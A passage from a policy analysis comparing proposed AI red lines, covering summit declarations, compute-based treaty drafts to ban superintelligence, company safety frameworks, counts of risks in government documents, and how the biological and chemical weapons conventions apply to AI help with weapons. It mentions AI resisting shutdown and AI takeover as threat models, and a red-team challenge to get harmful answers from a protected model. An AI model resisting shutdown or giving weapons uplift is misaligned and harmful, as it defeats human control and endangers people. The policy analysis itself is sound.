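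Governments did less with their half of the plan. The Paris summit's closing statement, in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists 58 countries among its signatories but contains no thresholds and does not mention weapons. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", but the only risk they promised to keep addressing was to information integrity. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* criticizes the summit for ignoring the earlier promises entirely. This is accurate about the thresholds but slightly unfair, since the statement does acknowledge the commitments.

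France, which hosted the next summit, renamed it the AI Action Summit, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a shift from safety towards the adoption of AI. China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. One of the objections from the British government, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, was that the statement did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Some critics still wanted thresholds, though not necessarily for weapons. Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* gave reasoning and speed as examples of capabilities that the thresholds might measure.

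The New Delhi summit of February 2026 moved further away from what was agreed in Seoul. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as endorsing its declaration, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom. The declaration recognises the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures", but does not mention weapons, thresholds or the Seoul summit. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies made new promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, to publish data on how people use AI and to test models in under-represented languages. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that participants had discussed national security risks and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that this had not affected the official outcome.

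The White House official Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI" (Perrigo 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*). That position would have made it difficult for any host to negotiate shared thresholds. Still, France and India had both signed the weapons paragraph in Seoul, and the declarations from the summits they later hosted had no such paragraph. If weapons assistance were the danger that states found easiest to agree on, we might expect it to remain in the declarations as the number of signatories grew from 27 countries to 58 and then 90. Its absence counts only slightly against the common-ground explanation, because the Paris and New Delhi declarations also left out loss of control.

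## What draft treaties and proposed bans use as triggers

At the summits, governments named weapons but did not promise to stop anything. Researchers, campaigners and a few legislators have drafted agreements and laws that would stop some AI development, with limits and penalties. Most of these drafts do not use weapons assistance as a trigger, which suggests that it is not the leading red line everywhere. None of the treaty drafts discussed below makes it a trigger on its own. They rely mainly on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, or on a system's general capability.

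### A ban on superintelligence

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that has long warned about losing control of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would promise never to develop or deploy superintelligence. The paper defines superintelligence as AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

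Nobody could safely test a system for that. The authors therefore add a presumption that anyone who exceeds the agreement's training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, those limits are what would stop a developer:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer submits its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run |
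| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions such as medical technology and self-driving cars |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Any larger cluster would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times as many operations to train.

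None of the articles mentions weapons assistance. The closest is a rule under which the coalition's technical body could pause approved training runs if monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Help with weapons might qualify, but the articles don't specify which capabilities count.

The text around the articles does list biological weapons among the dangers of misuse, and mentions them as a possible example of a threat too difficult to defend against. But it also says that humanity would probably survive such catastrophes, whereas an AI takeover could be permanent and would plausibly lead to extinction. This complicates the idea that weapons became a common red line because of the scale of the harm, since here scale is the reason to put loss of control first.

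A limit on compute also covers different systems from a limit on weapons assistance. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, planned to train a general-purpose model using 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The agreement would forbid the training run even if the model would have been useless to a weapons maker. If Larkfield trained a small biology model with fewer than 10²² operations, it would not need approval, even if the model turned out to be good at designing pathogens. The authors say models of that size have so far appeared innocuous, and they want to encourage specialised work such as drug discovery.

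Scher and colleagues modelled their draft's surprise inspections and dispute procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for regular review conferences. The draft itself is not about chemical or biological weapons. A proposal that cites a weapons treaty may therefore have nothing to do with weapons assistance.

### Earlier treaty drafts

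The 10²⁴ limit had already appeared two years earlier in Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which proposed a moratorium on systems above that level and regulation of those above 10²¹. The draft treaty also bans human-level AI, superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence systems", however much compute they use. Because the definitions include systems that pose severe security risks, a government could perhaps argue that the last category covers a model able to help with bioweapons. But Miotti mentions biological weapons only in the introduction, when reporting a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The draft leaves countries free to pass their own laws against particular dangerous capabilities.

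Most other proposals also start with compute, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals published since 2023. The review describes a treaty by Tolga Bilge that would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ operations and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti, Bilge and two co-authors, also recommends compute over the number of parameters in a model, because compute is easier to monitor.

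Scholefield and colleagues propose their own treaty, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would require rigorous oversight of any model above a compute threshold, including audits of the model and of the developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could then pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Help with weapons could lead to a pause, because Scholefield and colleagues count the creation of CBRN weapons among the risks they want to reduce. They don't single it out from the other risks they list, which include cyberattacks, fake content and loss of control.

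The treaty proposed by the campaign group PauseAI comes somewhat closer to a weapons trigger. It combines compute with other measures, including whether developers expect a model to be more capable than GPT-4, and uses tests for dangerous capabilities to decide whether work may continue. Scholefield and colleagues list nine examples of such capabilities, with "weapons acquisition" fifth, between political strategy and long-horizon planning. They describe a similar role for tests in *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for coordination among AI developers rather than a treaty between states.

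### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that uses general capability as its main trigger. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

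The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a system for reviewing models. The pause has no trigger in the usual sense, because passing the law would be enough to start it and nobody would have to find a dangerous capability first.

The bill also covers "precursor" traits, which a system might have before it became superintelligent. The sponsors' summary gives two examples of dangerous capabilities, subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and says the agency would supervise their removal. Sanders' office went further in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, saying the Act would outlaw systems with abilities like resisting shutdown. The sponsors did not use weapons assistance to explain their bill, though the agency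 might well add it to its list.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' Senate office, says the bill aims to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control". Sanders made the same argument to the Associated Press (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The sponsors mention nuclear weapons only as a comparison, likening their maximum sentence of 20 years to existing penalties for unlawfully developing such weapons. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that a British lawmaker who supports a similar ban warned of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

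Other American bills use different triggers. A draft from Sanders' Senate office (2026) would halt the construction of AI data centres. A bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lists weaponisation as one of several harms.

| Proposal | What would stop development | Where weapons assistance comes in |
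|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations; human-level AI or beyond | Mentioned in the introduction; possibly covered by a general clause |
| PauseAI's treaty | Failing tests for dangerous capabilities, for models above a threshold | Possibly one of the capabilities tested |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A finding of unacceptable risk, for models above a compute threshold | One of several risks |
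| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Training above 10²⁴ operations; superintelligence | Discussed outside the articles |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The passage of the law; human-level capability; precursor traits | Absent from the sponsors' summary |

### Why drafters choose compute

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. A developer can estimate in advance how many operations a training run will use, so inspectors can stop the run before it starts. A test for weapons assistance normally needs a model to test, and by then the capability already exists. Governments would then have to control how people used that model as well as how companies trained new ones, and somebody might steal the model.

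Rival governments also need a rule they can check. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a small number of suppliers and use a lot of electricity. A numerical limit also leaves less room for argument. Scher and colleagues compare their limit to the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

People also disagree about whether developers should have to show that a model is safe or others should have to show that it is dangerous. Under a weapons trigger, development continues until someone shows that a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two views. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will need such proof and wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause. Miotti and co-author Akash Wasil think developers should have to provide evidence of safety, as companies do in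 other high-risk industries, though they admit that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. A compute limit suits their view better, because a large model needs permission even if nobody has found anything wrong with it.

The main weakness of compute as a trigger is that it measures danger only indirectly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations three years from now would be about as capable as one trained today with 27 times as many. They would therefore let the coalition lower the limits and would ban research that makes training more efficient, which they concede is controversial.

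A trigger based on general capability avoids this problem because it covers a superintelligent system however little compute it took, but it is much harder to define. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits their bill would ban. The sponsors may not mind, since they want to pause advanced development anyway. A court would still have to decide which systems "match" human performance and on how many tasks.

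Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sees a similar difficulty with limits on specific capabilities. Such limits could capture the danger directly, but drafters lack definitions that developers could not evade. Finke's examples are systems that can replicate themselves, do a large share of today's cognitive work, or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level. Even this list omits weapons assistance, although it is only illustrative.

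### Where weapons triggers are more common

Help with weapons appears more often in proposals for safeguards, such as those in the Carnegie Endowment's primer and the biology half of the scientists' London statement.

Scher and colleagues' paper contains the same division. The articles that would halt training don't mention CBRN risks, but an appendix of steps that governments could take immediately does. Two of those steps address CBRN risks without stopping anyone from training a model. In one, the United States would work with China on standards for testing models for CBRN risks and for releasing model weights, the files that let anyone run a model. In the other, a US agency would assess what advanced AI means for CBRN and cyber threats.

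This division makes sense. If a drafter fears that someone will use AI to make a pathogen, refusals, monitoring and restricted access may be enough, and a halt to all frontier training would stop a lot of unrelated work to achieve the same thing. A weapons trigger is a poor choice for a drafter who fears superintelligence, because a company could make its model refuse every question about pathogens and still keep working towards superintelligence.

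The scientists' proposals from Beijing and Venice are exceptions, since both could have halted development over weapons assistance. Righetti's example of a test that would justify a pause is a randomised trial of whether AI enables non-experts to create bioweapons, chosen because the result would be hard to dismiss. A high score on a written biology exam would persuade fewer people, because a model that answers questions well cannot necessarily help a novice build anything.

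The treaty drafts also overlap in authors and advisers, so they are not independent support for using compute as a trigger. Miotti drew on Bilge's treaty, the two then wrote *A Narrow Path* together, and Scholefield and colleagues thank Bilge for advice. Finke assumes a compute cap like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft and thanks Scher for comments. People who write treaties to halt AI also tend to be those who worry most about losing control of it. Diplomats who started from a fear of terrorism might have written something quite different. Still, these texts offer little support for the claim that weapons assistance is the top reason to halt AI development.

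### Weapons as a reason to keep a halt in place

A halt that began because of superintelligence could continue because models still helped people make weapons. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their restrictions only after researchers have a long record of solving AI control problems, and they add "strong misuse and proliferation controls" as another possible condition. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the compute limit. Those conditions would have to address catastrophic misuse as well as rogue AI and severe social disruption.

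Finke examined past treaties on arms and the environment, including the Biological Weapons Convention, and found none that set specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Drafters of an AI treaty would therefore have little precedent for including such criteria. One possible criterion is that developers build a capable model that paid testers cannot trick into giving harmful answers. In a 2025 experiment that Finke cites, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a protected model, and none got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

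## How often weapons assistance appears when proposals are counted

None of the treaty drafts makes weapons assistance a trigger on its own, but those drafts are a small share of the writing on AI limits. Several groups have counted the dangers named in larger sets of documents and meetings. Weapons assistance appears in nearly every company safety framework. In US federal documents, the category that includes it ranks tenth of 24 risks, and it is almost absent from other governments' prohibitions.

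### The red-line workshops

The Global Call's organisers held six workshops in six months, in New York, London, Singapore, Delhi and twice in France. Participants included officials from the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Japan and elsewhere, researchers from AI companies, and people from civil society. According to the organisers, the same six domains "surfaced independently" every time: help with CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and child safety.

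All six domains score six out of six, so the workshops show that weapons assistance is one of the common red lines, but not that it is the most common.

The London workshop took place in December 2025 as part of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law. The Future Society sorted the participants' ideas under seven headings rather than six. The London list combines manipulation and children's safety under one heading and adds two others: autonomous control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice. To arrive at the same six headings everywhere, somebody must have merged or dropped some of what the London participants said.

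The position of CBRN also changes within the London report. It is fourth in the table of contents, third in the main list and first in the annex, so a researcher who recorded which danger came first would get a different answer from each. The report also lists 18 individual red lines that participants discussed. Only one concerns CBRN, fewer than in any other domain, while four concern human rights and justice. Participants may have found that one sentence was enough to cover weapons.

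It is probably too strong to say that the six domains emerged independently. The Future Society, which runs the Global Call with the French Center for AI Safety, built the London session on the campaign, selected the discussion groups, and transcribed and analysed their discussions. It notes that the red lines "do not represent full consensus", only ideas with notable support. An invitation to another workshop, at *AI Safety Connect Day*, also describes the session as building on the Global Call and lists the campaign's two lead organisers among the speakers. Most people who accept such an invitation will have seen the campaign's examples of red lines, which include weapons of mass destruction. The workshops are therefore decent evidence that experts from many countries accept a red line on weapons, but much weaker evidence that they would have proposed it unprompted.

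### Company safety frameworks

Weapons assistance does best among companies. The December 2025 edition of METR's comparison summarises the dangers covered by twelve company frameworks, and eleven of them include biological weapons. The exception is Cohere, whose framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. Adding up the entries in METR's summary gives these totals:

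| Danger | Frameworks that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 11 |
| Chemical weapons | 9 |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 6 |
| Cyberattacks | 10, or 11 if Cohere's entry on malware counts |
| Automated AI research or loss of control | 8 |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 |

Weapons assistance leads by at most one framework, and that lead disappears if helping someone write malware counts as a cyber danger. METR names biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the three most common concerns, but doesn't say which is most common.

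Nuclear weapons appear in only about half as many frameworks as biological weapons. This counts against both treaty precedent and existing CBRN offices as explanations, since both also apply to nuclear weapons. Fewer frameworks cover loss of control than cover biological weapons, which counts slightly against scale of harm as the explanation.

In METR's summary, seven of the twelve frameworks list weapons first, three list cyberattacks first and one, from the South Korean company Naver, lists loss of control first. Nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. Every framework that covers weapons has at least one of these two kinds of condition, but companies generally apply the same conditions to the other dangers they track, so this doesn't set weapons apart.

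A second comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), found that companies typically monitor two to four domains, drawn from CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Most did not explain why they left the others out. OpenAI and Meta published criteria that require a harm to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible, but neither explained why the dangers it left out don't meet them.

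### Government documents

In government documents, by contrast, weapons are not among the five most widely covered risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* uses a language model to check more than 1,000 documents against 24 kinds of risk. The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and policies kept by a research centre at Georgetown University. The Initiative reports that the five risks covered most widely are security vulnerabilities in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency.

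The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that most of the documents are American and that the model tends to overrate documents that use governance language. The initiative also discounts the high ranking of governance failure because the model misapplied that category.

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report how often 24 risks appear in 684 US federal documents, both proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. The weapons category, which also includes cyberattacks and mass harm, ranks tenth, appearing in 112 documents, or about one in six. Security vulnerabilities rank first, appearing in 332.

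Of the 112 documents that mention weapons or cyberattacks, 48 (43%) describe specific measures in some detail, usually in at least a paragraph. That is the third-highest share of any risk. Of the 38 documents that mention AI systems pursuing goals of their own, ten go into detail. Federal officials and legislators raised weapons and cyberattacks less often than several routine problems, but when they did, they were more likely to describe what should be done.

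The figure of 112 could overstate or understate how many documents address weapons assistance. It would include a bill that dealt at length with ransomware and ignored pathogens. Some of the 123 documents in a separate category, for AI with dangerous capabilities, may also concern weapons. The MIT researchers compared the language model's judgements with those of human experts on only six documents before coding the whole archive.

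The bigger problem is that most of these documents had no reason to contain a red line. One is a section of a flood-forecasting law that sets up research fellowships at the National Weather Service and mentions AI as a possible topic. Weapons rank tenth in this collection mostly because the federal government deals with so many other AI matters, so the ranking doesn't show that drafters of red lines would put weapons tenth.

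*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, avoids this by choosing 21 prominent laws, declarations and company policies. Its author scored each from 0 to 3 on 29 risks, with 1 for a mention, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Security and conflict risks averaged 0.73, behind alignment and control risks at 1.04. The published averages don't separate weapons from other security risks. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on security and conflict, and the EU's AI Act scored 0.5.

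The author concludes that governance follows "institutional capability as opposed to risk magnitude", meaning that drafters cover the risks they already have tools for. This would suggest that existing offices or testing explain the pattern better than the scale of the risk does. However, one person did the scoring, and the conclusion is an interpretation of the pattern rather than something the scores measure.

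### Prohibitions outside the United States and China

Weapons assistance is least prominent in the count that most directly concerns red lines. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied places that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how people use frontier models, including Brazil, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union. They read the original text of laws, guidelines, strategies and bills published up to the end of July 2026 and found 101 within their scope.

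The 101 documents contain 127 prohibitions. Ninety forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid a harmful outcome. One of the 127 concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities.

Schwab and colleagues found only one prohibition on CBRN, although their method should, if anything, have favoured weapons provisions. They normally required a document to define general-purpose AI or address risks specific to it. Only provisions on CBRN uplift or loss of control passed that test automatically.

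Schwab and colleagues also compared the prohibitions with the workshop lists. The Global Call's six domains cover 43% of the prohibitions, and the Athens Roundtable's seven cover 54%. Most of the difference comes from human rights and justice, a domain missing from the Global Call's list. It includes eight EU bans on practices such as scraping facial images to build databases. These bans are part of what Schwab and colleagues call the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in their sample. The workshop experts and the legislators in these countries evidently had different concerns.

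Weapons appear more often in provisions that only call for risk assessment. Eleven of these name CBRN and eleven name loss of control, while cyber risks and fundamental rights are named in 21 each. Six of the eleven CBRN provisions apply before a model's release, five in EU documents and one in a voluntary testing framework from Singapore. Most of these governments name weapons assistance only as a hazard, if they name it at all. None of the 127 prohibitions takes effect at a set level of capability, unlike the thresholds in company frameworks.

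The choice of documents and existing weapons bans may explain some of the absence. Schwab and colleagues excluded general laws that don't deal with AI, as well as defence and national security documents, where rules on weapons are most likely to be. Countries that have joined the biological and chemical weapons conventions must already outlaw the weapons themselves, so their legislators may see no need for a separate ban on using AI to make them. The sample of twenty jurisdictions also excludes the United States and China, and Schwab and colleagues say they did not choose it to be representative.

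### Ten documents and four tests

These counts use different documents and different tests. Some record whether a document mentions a danger, and others whether it forbids something. A small example with ten documents shows how much the choice of test matters.

The first test is whether a document names help with biological, chemical or other mass-casualty weapons as a danger. The second is whether it puts this danger before every other. The third is whether such help actually triggers a duty under the document, and the fourth is whether that duty includes stopping the training or release of a model.

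Nine of the documents are red-line statements, summit agreements, company policies, codes and drafts. The tenth is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the only binding international treaty on AI. According to Schwab and colleagues, it mentions neither help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons nor loss of control. The count includes only the articles of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement and only the sponsors' summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

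| Document | Weapons named? | Danger named first | Weapons a trigger? | Halt attached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' Beijing statement (2024) | Yes | Loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Scientists' London statement (2026) | Yes | Cyberattacks | Yes | No |
| Global Call, signed text (2025) | Yes, as engineered pandemics | Weapons | No | No |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | No | None | No | No |
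| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Yes | Weapons | No | No |
| OpenAI's framework, version 2 (2025) | Yes | Weapons | Yes | Yes |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Yes | Weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement (2025) | No | Loss of control | No | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | No | Loss of control | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | No | Harm to human rights | No | No |

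Several of these entries are judgement calls. The Beijing statement gets a "yes" for a halt because IDAIS wanted international rules to prevent the development and deployment of systems that breach its red lines. The EU code also gets a "yes" because it requires developers not to proceed while a risk is unacceptable. Bans on superintelligence and thresholds for AI that improves itself are counted as loss of control, though some people would dispute that classification.

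Applying the same tests to weapons' two main rivals gives the following totals:

| Test | Weapons assistance | Loss of control | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 6 | At least 7 | 5 |
| Named first | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Operative trigger | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Halt attached | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Weapons assistance leads on only one of the four tests, how often a danger is named first. Loss of control is mentioned most often, and it ties with cyberattacks for the lead both as a trigger and as a reason to halt. The lead for weapons also depends on counting "engineered pandemics" in the Global Call as weapons. Otherwise, weapons and loss of control tie at three. Someone who skims the openings of these documents could conclude that weapons are the leading red line, but the duties don't support that conclusion.

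### How the choice of documents tilts the result

Replacing two of the ten documents is enough to change which category leads. If we replaced Scher and colleagues' agreement and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with the frameworks of Microsoft and Amazon, weapons would come first in six documents and loss of control in only one. Weapons would also overtake loss of control as a trigger, by six to five, and tie with cyberattacks.

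We could instead keep those two and replace OpenAI's framework and the EU code with South Korea's AI law, which names no catastrophic danger, and the EU AI Act's list of banned practices. Only four documents would then name weapons, and only the Beijing statement would link them to a halt.

Both selections are defensible. The first suits a study of what frontier developers have agreed to, and the second leans towards public law. But both count every document equally, which is a problem because a campaign's open letter gets the same weight as a binding treaty.

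### Copied lists and shared authors

The documents in these counts also influenced one another, which makes agreement look broader than it is. METR proposed the idea of a company safety framework in 2023, before it began comparing them, and the first company adopted one that September. Later companies could read the earlier frameworks. METR's totals would be the same whether a company writing its framework in 2025 had thought hard about biological weapons or had copied the heading from an earlier framework.

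Some of the copying is deliberate. *AI Red Lines: A Research Agenda*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes merging the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers into a common minimum. Campaigners could then say that "all major labs already support this minimum red line". The work began in October 2025 at a New York meeting on coordination between frontier companies, apparently the first of the Global Call's six workshops. If so, the discussion there started partly from company frameworks. Nearly all of these already covered biological weapons and cyberattacks, so both very likely came up.

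Even the study of middle powers has links to the campaign. One of its authors works at The Future Society, and the Global Call's two lead organisers commented on it or helped check its findings. These links don't seem to have made the results more favourable to the workshop lists, although a shortage of national prohibitions does support the campaign's case for an international agreement.

A better count would use a rule set in advance to choose documents, group those with the same drafters, and record dates. If the first company framework covers biological weapons and ten later ones repeat the entry in similar words, the later ones are evidence that the idea spread, but little evidence of why anyone chose it.

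## What the biological and chemical weapons treaties already forbid

Companies and campaigners copied some red lines from one another, but they could have taken the red line on weapons from international law. When scientists first warned about weapons assistance, in Oxford in 2023, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) had been in force for 48 years and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) for 26. The treaties are a good explanation for the red line only if they resemble it, and if other dangers covered by similar law have attracted similar red lines.

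### A ban that depends on purpose

In Article I of the BWC, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents and toxins that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article doesn't name any germs. A laboratory may grow a dangerous bacterium to develop a vaccine, but not to hurt people. Lawyers call this test of purpose the general purpose criterion.

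Article II of the CWC similarly defines toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and their types and amounts fit that purpose. The convention also lists particular chemicals to determine what states must declare to inspectors, but an unlisted chemical can still be a chemical weapon.

This wording keeps the treaties from going out of date. In the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026), the international lawyer Barry de Vries considers the BWC's scope broad enough to cover new technologies, including AI. Sundaram writes in *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* that whether someone used AI is "immaterial" to whether the conventions apply.

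A well-known demonstration illustrates the test. The Future of Life Institute's *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* describes software at a toxicology company that identified 40,000 toxins in less than six hours. The researchers wanted to expose a danger and made none of the chemicals, so they had not developed a chemical weapon. Someone who ran the same software intending to poison a crowd would arguably have started to develop one.

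### Help "in any way"

The provisions closest to the AI red line are those on helping others. Under Article I(1)(d) of the CWC, states promise never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention prohibits. The provision sets no minimum amount of help and applies whether the recipient is a head of state or a lone individual.

Article III of the BWC is narrower than summaries often suggest. In *Biological Weapons Convention*, the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) paraphrases it as a promise not to assist "anyone". In the treaty itself, states promise not to transfer biological weapons to any recipient whatsoever, but the promise not to assist mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations, not terrorists. Members have since agreed at review conferences that the article covers recipients at every level, including sub-national ones.

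The Chemical Weapons Convention is therefore the closer model for a red line on weapons assistance, even though people who write AI red lines tend to worry more about biological weapons.

### How the ban reaches private people

Both conventions bind only states, which must extend the prohibition to everyone else. Article IV of the BWC requires each state to take any measures necessary to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory. Article VII of the CWC is more specific, requiring each state to forbid people and companies under its jurisdiction to do anything the convention forbids states to do, and to back the ban with criminal penalties.

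Some legislators copied the treaty's wording into national law. The prohibitions in Pakistan's ordinance, as published by Derechos, begin with "No person shall" and include assisting, encouraging or inducing any other person "in any way". India gave Article I the force of law by attaching it to a statute, according to the text from its national authority, NACWC. As written, both countries' laws already forbid an AI company to help someone make a chemical weapon.

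Resolution 1540 extended these duties to states outside the treaties. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* traces the resolution to a 2003 speech in which President George W. Bush asked the Security Council to criminalise proliferation by non-state actors. The Council adopted the resolution in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allowed it to set binding rules, according to a Chatham House legal briefing.

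*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) places three main requirements on states. Paragraph 1 bars them from supporting non-state actors who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Paragraph 2 requires them to outlaw such attempts, as well as joining in "as an accomplice" or helping to carry them out or pay for them. Paragraph 3 requires them to control related materials, including through export controls.

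The resolution's definition of "related materials" includes technology, but only if existing treaties and arrangements cover it or a government has put it on a control list. A chatbot would not qualify merely because it could help with a weapon. In paragraph 8, the Council also calls on states to inform industry about its obligations, which is perhaps the part of the resolution that applies most naturally to AI companies.

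### Which phrases the AI texts borrow

Three of the AI texts discussed earlier cite the two conventions. They borrow less of the legal wording than those citations suggest:

| Phrase or rule | Where it appears in law | Scientists' Beijing statement | Seoul ministers' statement | Global Call's weapons example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop, produce, acquire, use | CWC; Resolution 1540 has "manufacture" for "produce" | "Design" only | All four | "Development" only |
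| Non-state actors | Resolution 1540 | No | Yes | No |
| Means of delivery | BWC and Resolution 1540 | No | Yes | No |
| Help "in any way" | BWC and CWC | No, help must be substantial | No, help must be meaningful | No, "facilitate" |
| Encourage or induce | BWC and CWC | No | No | No |
| Exception for peaceful purposes | BWC and CWC | No | No | No |

The ministers followed the wording of the conventions most closely, while the scientists and campaigners mostly cited the conventions without using their language.

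The two biggest changes, dropping the test of purpose and adding a threshold for help, are probably connected. The treaties can forbid help "in any way" because the test of purpose excludes innocent help. A chemistry teacher has not assisted a weapons programme just because a former student becomes a poisoner. An AI model answers millions of strangers whose intent is often unclear. A red line that forbade any help, regardless of purpose, would cover a chemistry textbook. The Beijing scientists and the Seoul ministers dealt with this by setting a threshold for how much help counts.

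For *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,235 harmful requests to test the safety of AI models. They based their weapons categories on the biological and chemical weapons conventions and the American and Korean laws that implement them. They used a separate measure to score a model's answers, asking whether each one provides "measurable uplift in harm".

### If a model helped a private person

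Suppose a man hides his purpose and gets substantial help with a chemical weapon from a general-purpose model made by Larkfield, the invented company. The police arrest him before he finishes the weapon. His country and Larkfield's have both joined the conventions and passed the laws the conventions require.

The man has committed a crime under national law, but he has not breached the convention, because only states can do that. The model has breached neither, because it is not a state or a legal person.

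Larkfield's position is less clear. It did help him, and a law like Pakistan's forbids help "in any way". But a prosecutor would normally have to prove that the company knew what he was doing or meant to help. American laws on both kinds of weapon, for example, apply to people who act "knowingly". Larkfield built its model for ordinary work and the man deceived it, so a court would probably not convict. The case would be stronger if the company had released the model without safeguards after its own tests showed that novices could get this help, though even then Larkfield would look reckless rather than complicit.

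Larkfield's government has probably not broken international law. A private company's conduct doesn't normally count as the state's own, so the government has not assisted anyone. It would have been in breach if it had never outlawed biological and chemical weapons, whether or not anyone misused a model. Arguably, the duty to prevent biological weapons, or the duty in Resolution 1540 to adopt effective controls, also requires governments to regulate models known to be dangerous. But the treaties leave states a lot of freedom in choosing their measures.

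Only the man, therefore, has clearly broken the law. A red line like the one from Beijing would also apply to Larkfield, because such a red line depends on what the model can do, not on what the company knew. This gives drafters a reason to propose a red line even though the weapons are already illegal.

The result would be different if Larkfield had trained a model specifically to design nerve agents for a hostile buyer, because that model would have an obvious purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some capabilities that people could misuse for biological weapons are also useful in medical research.

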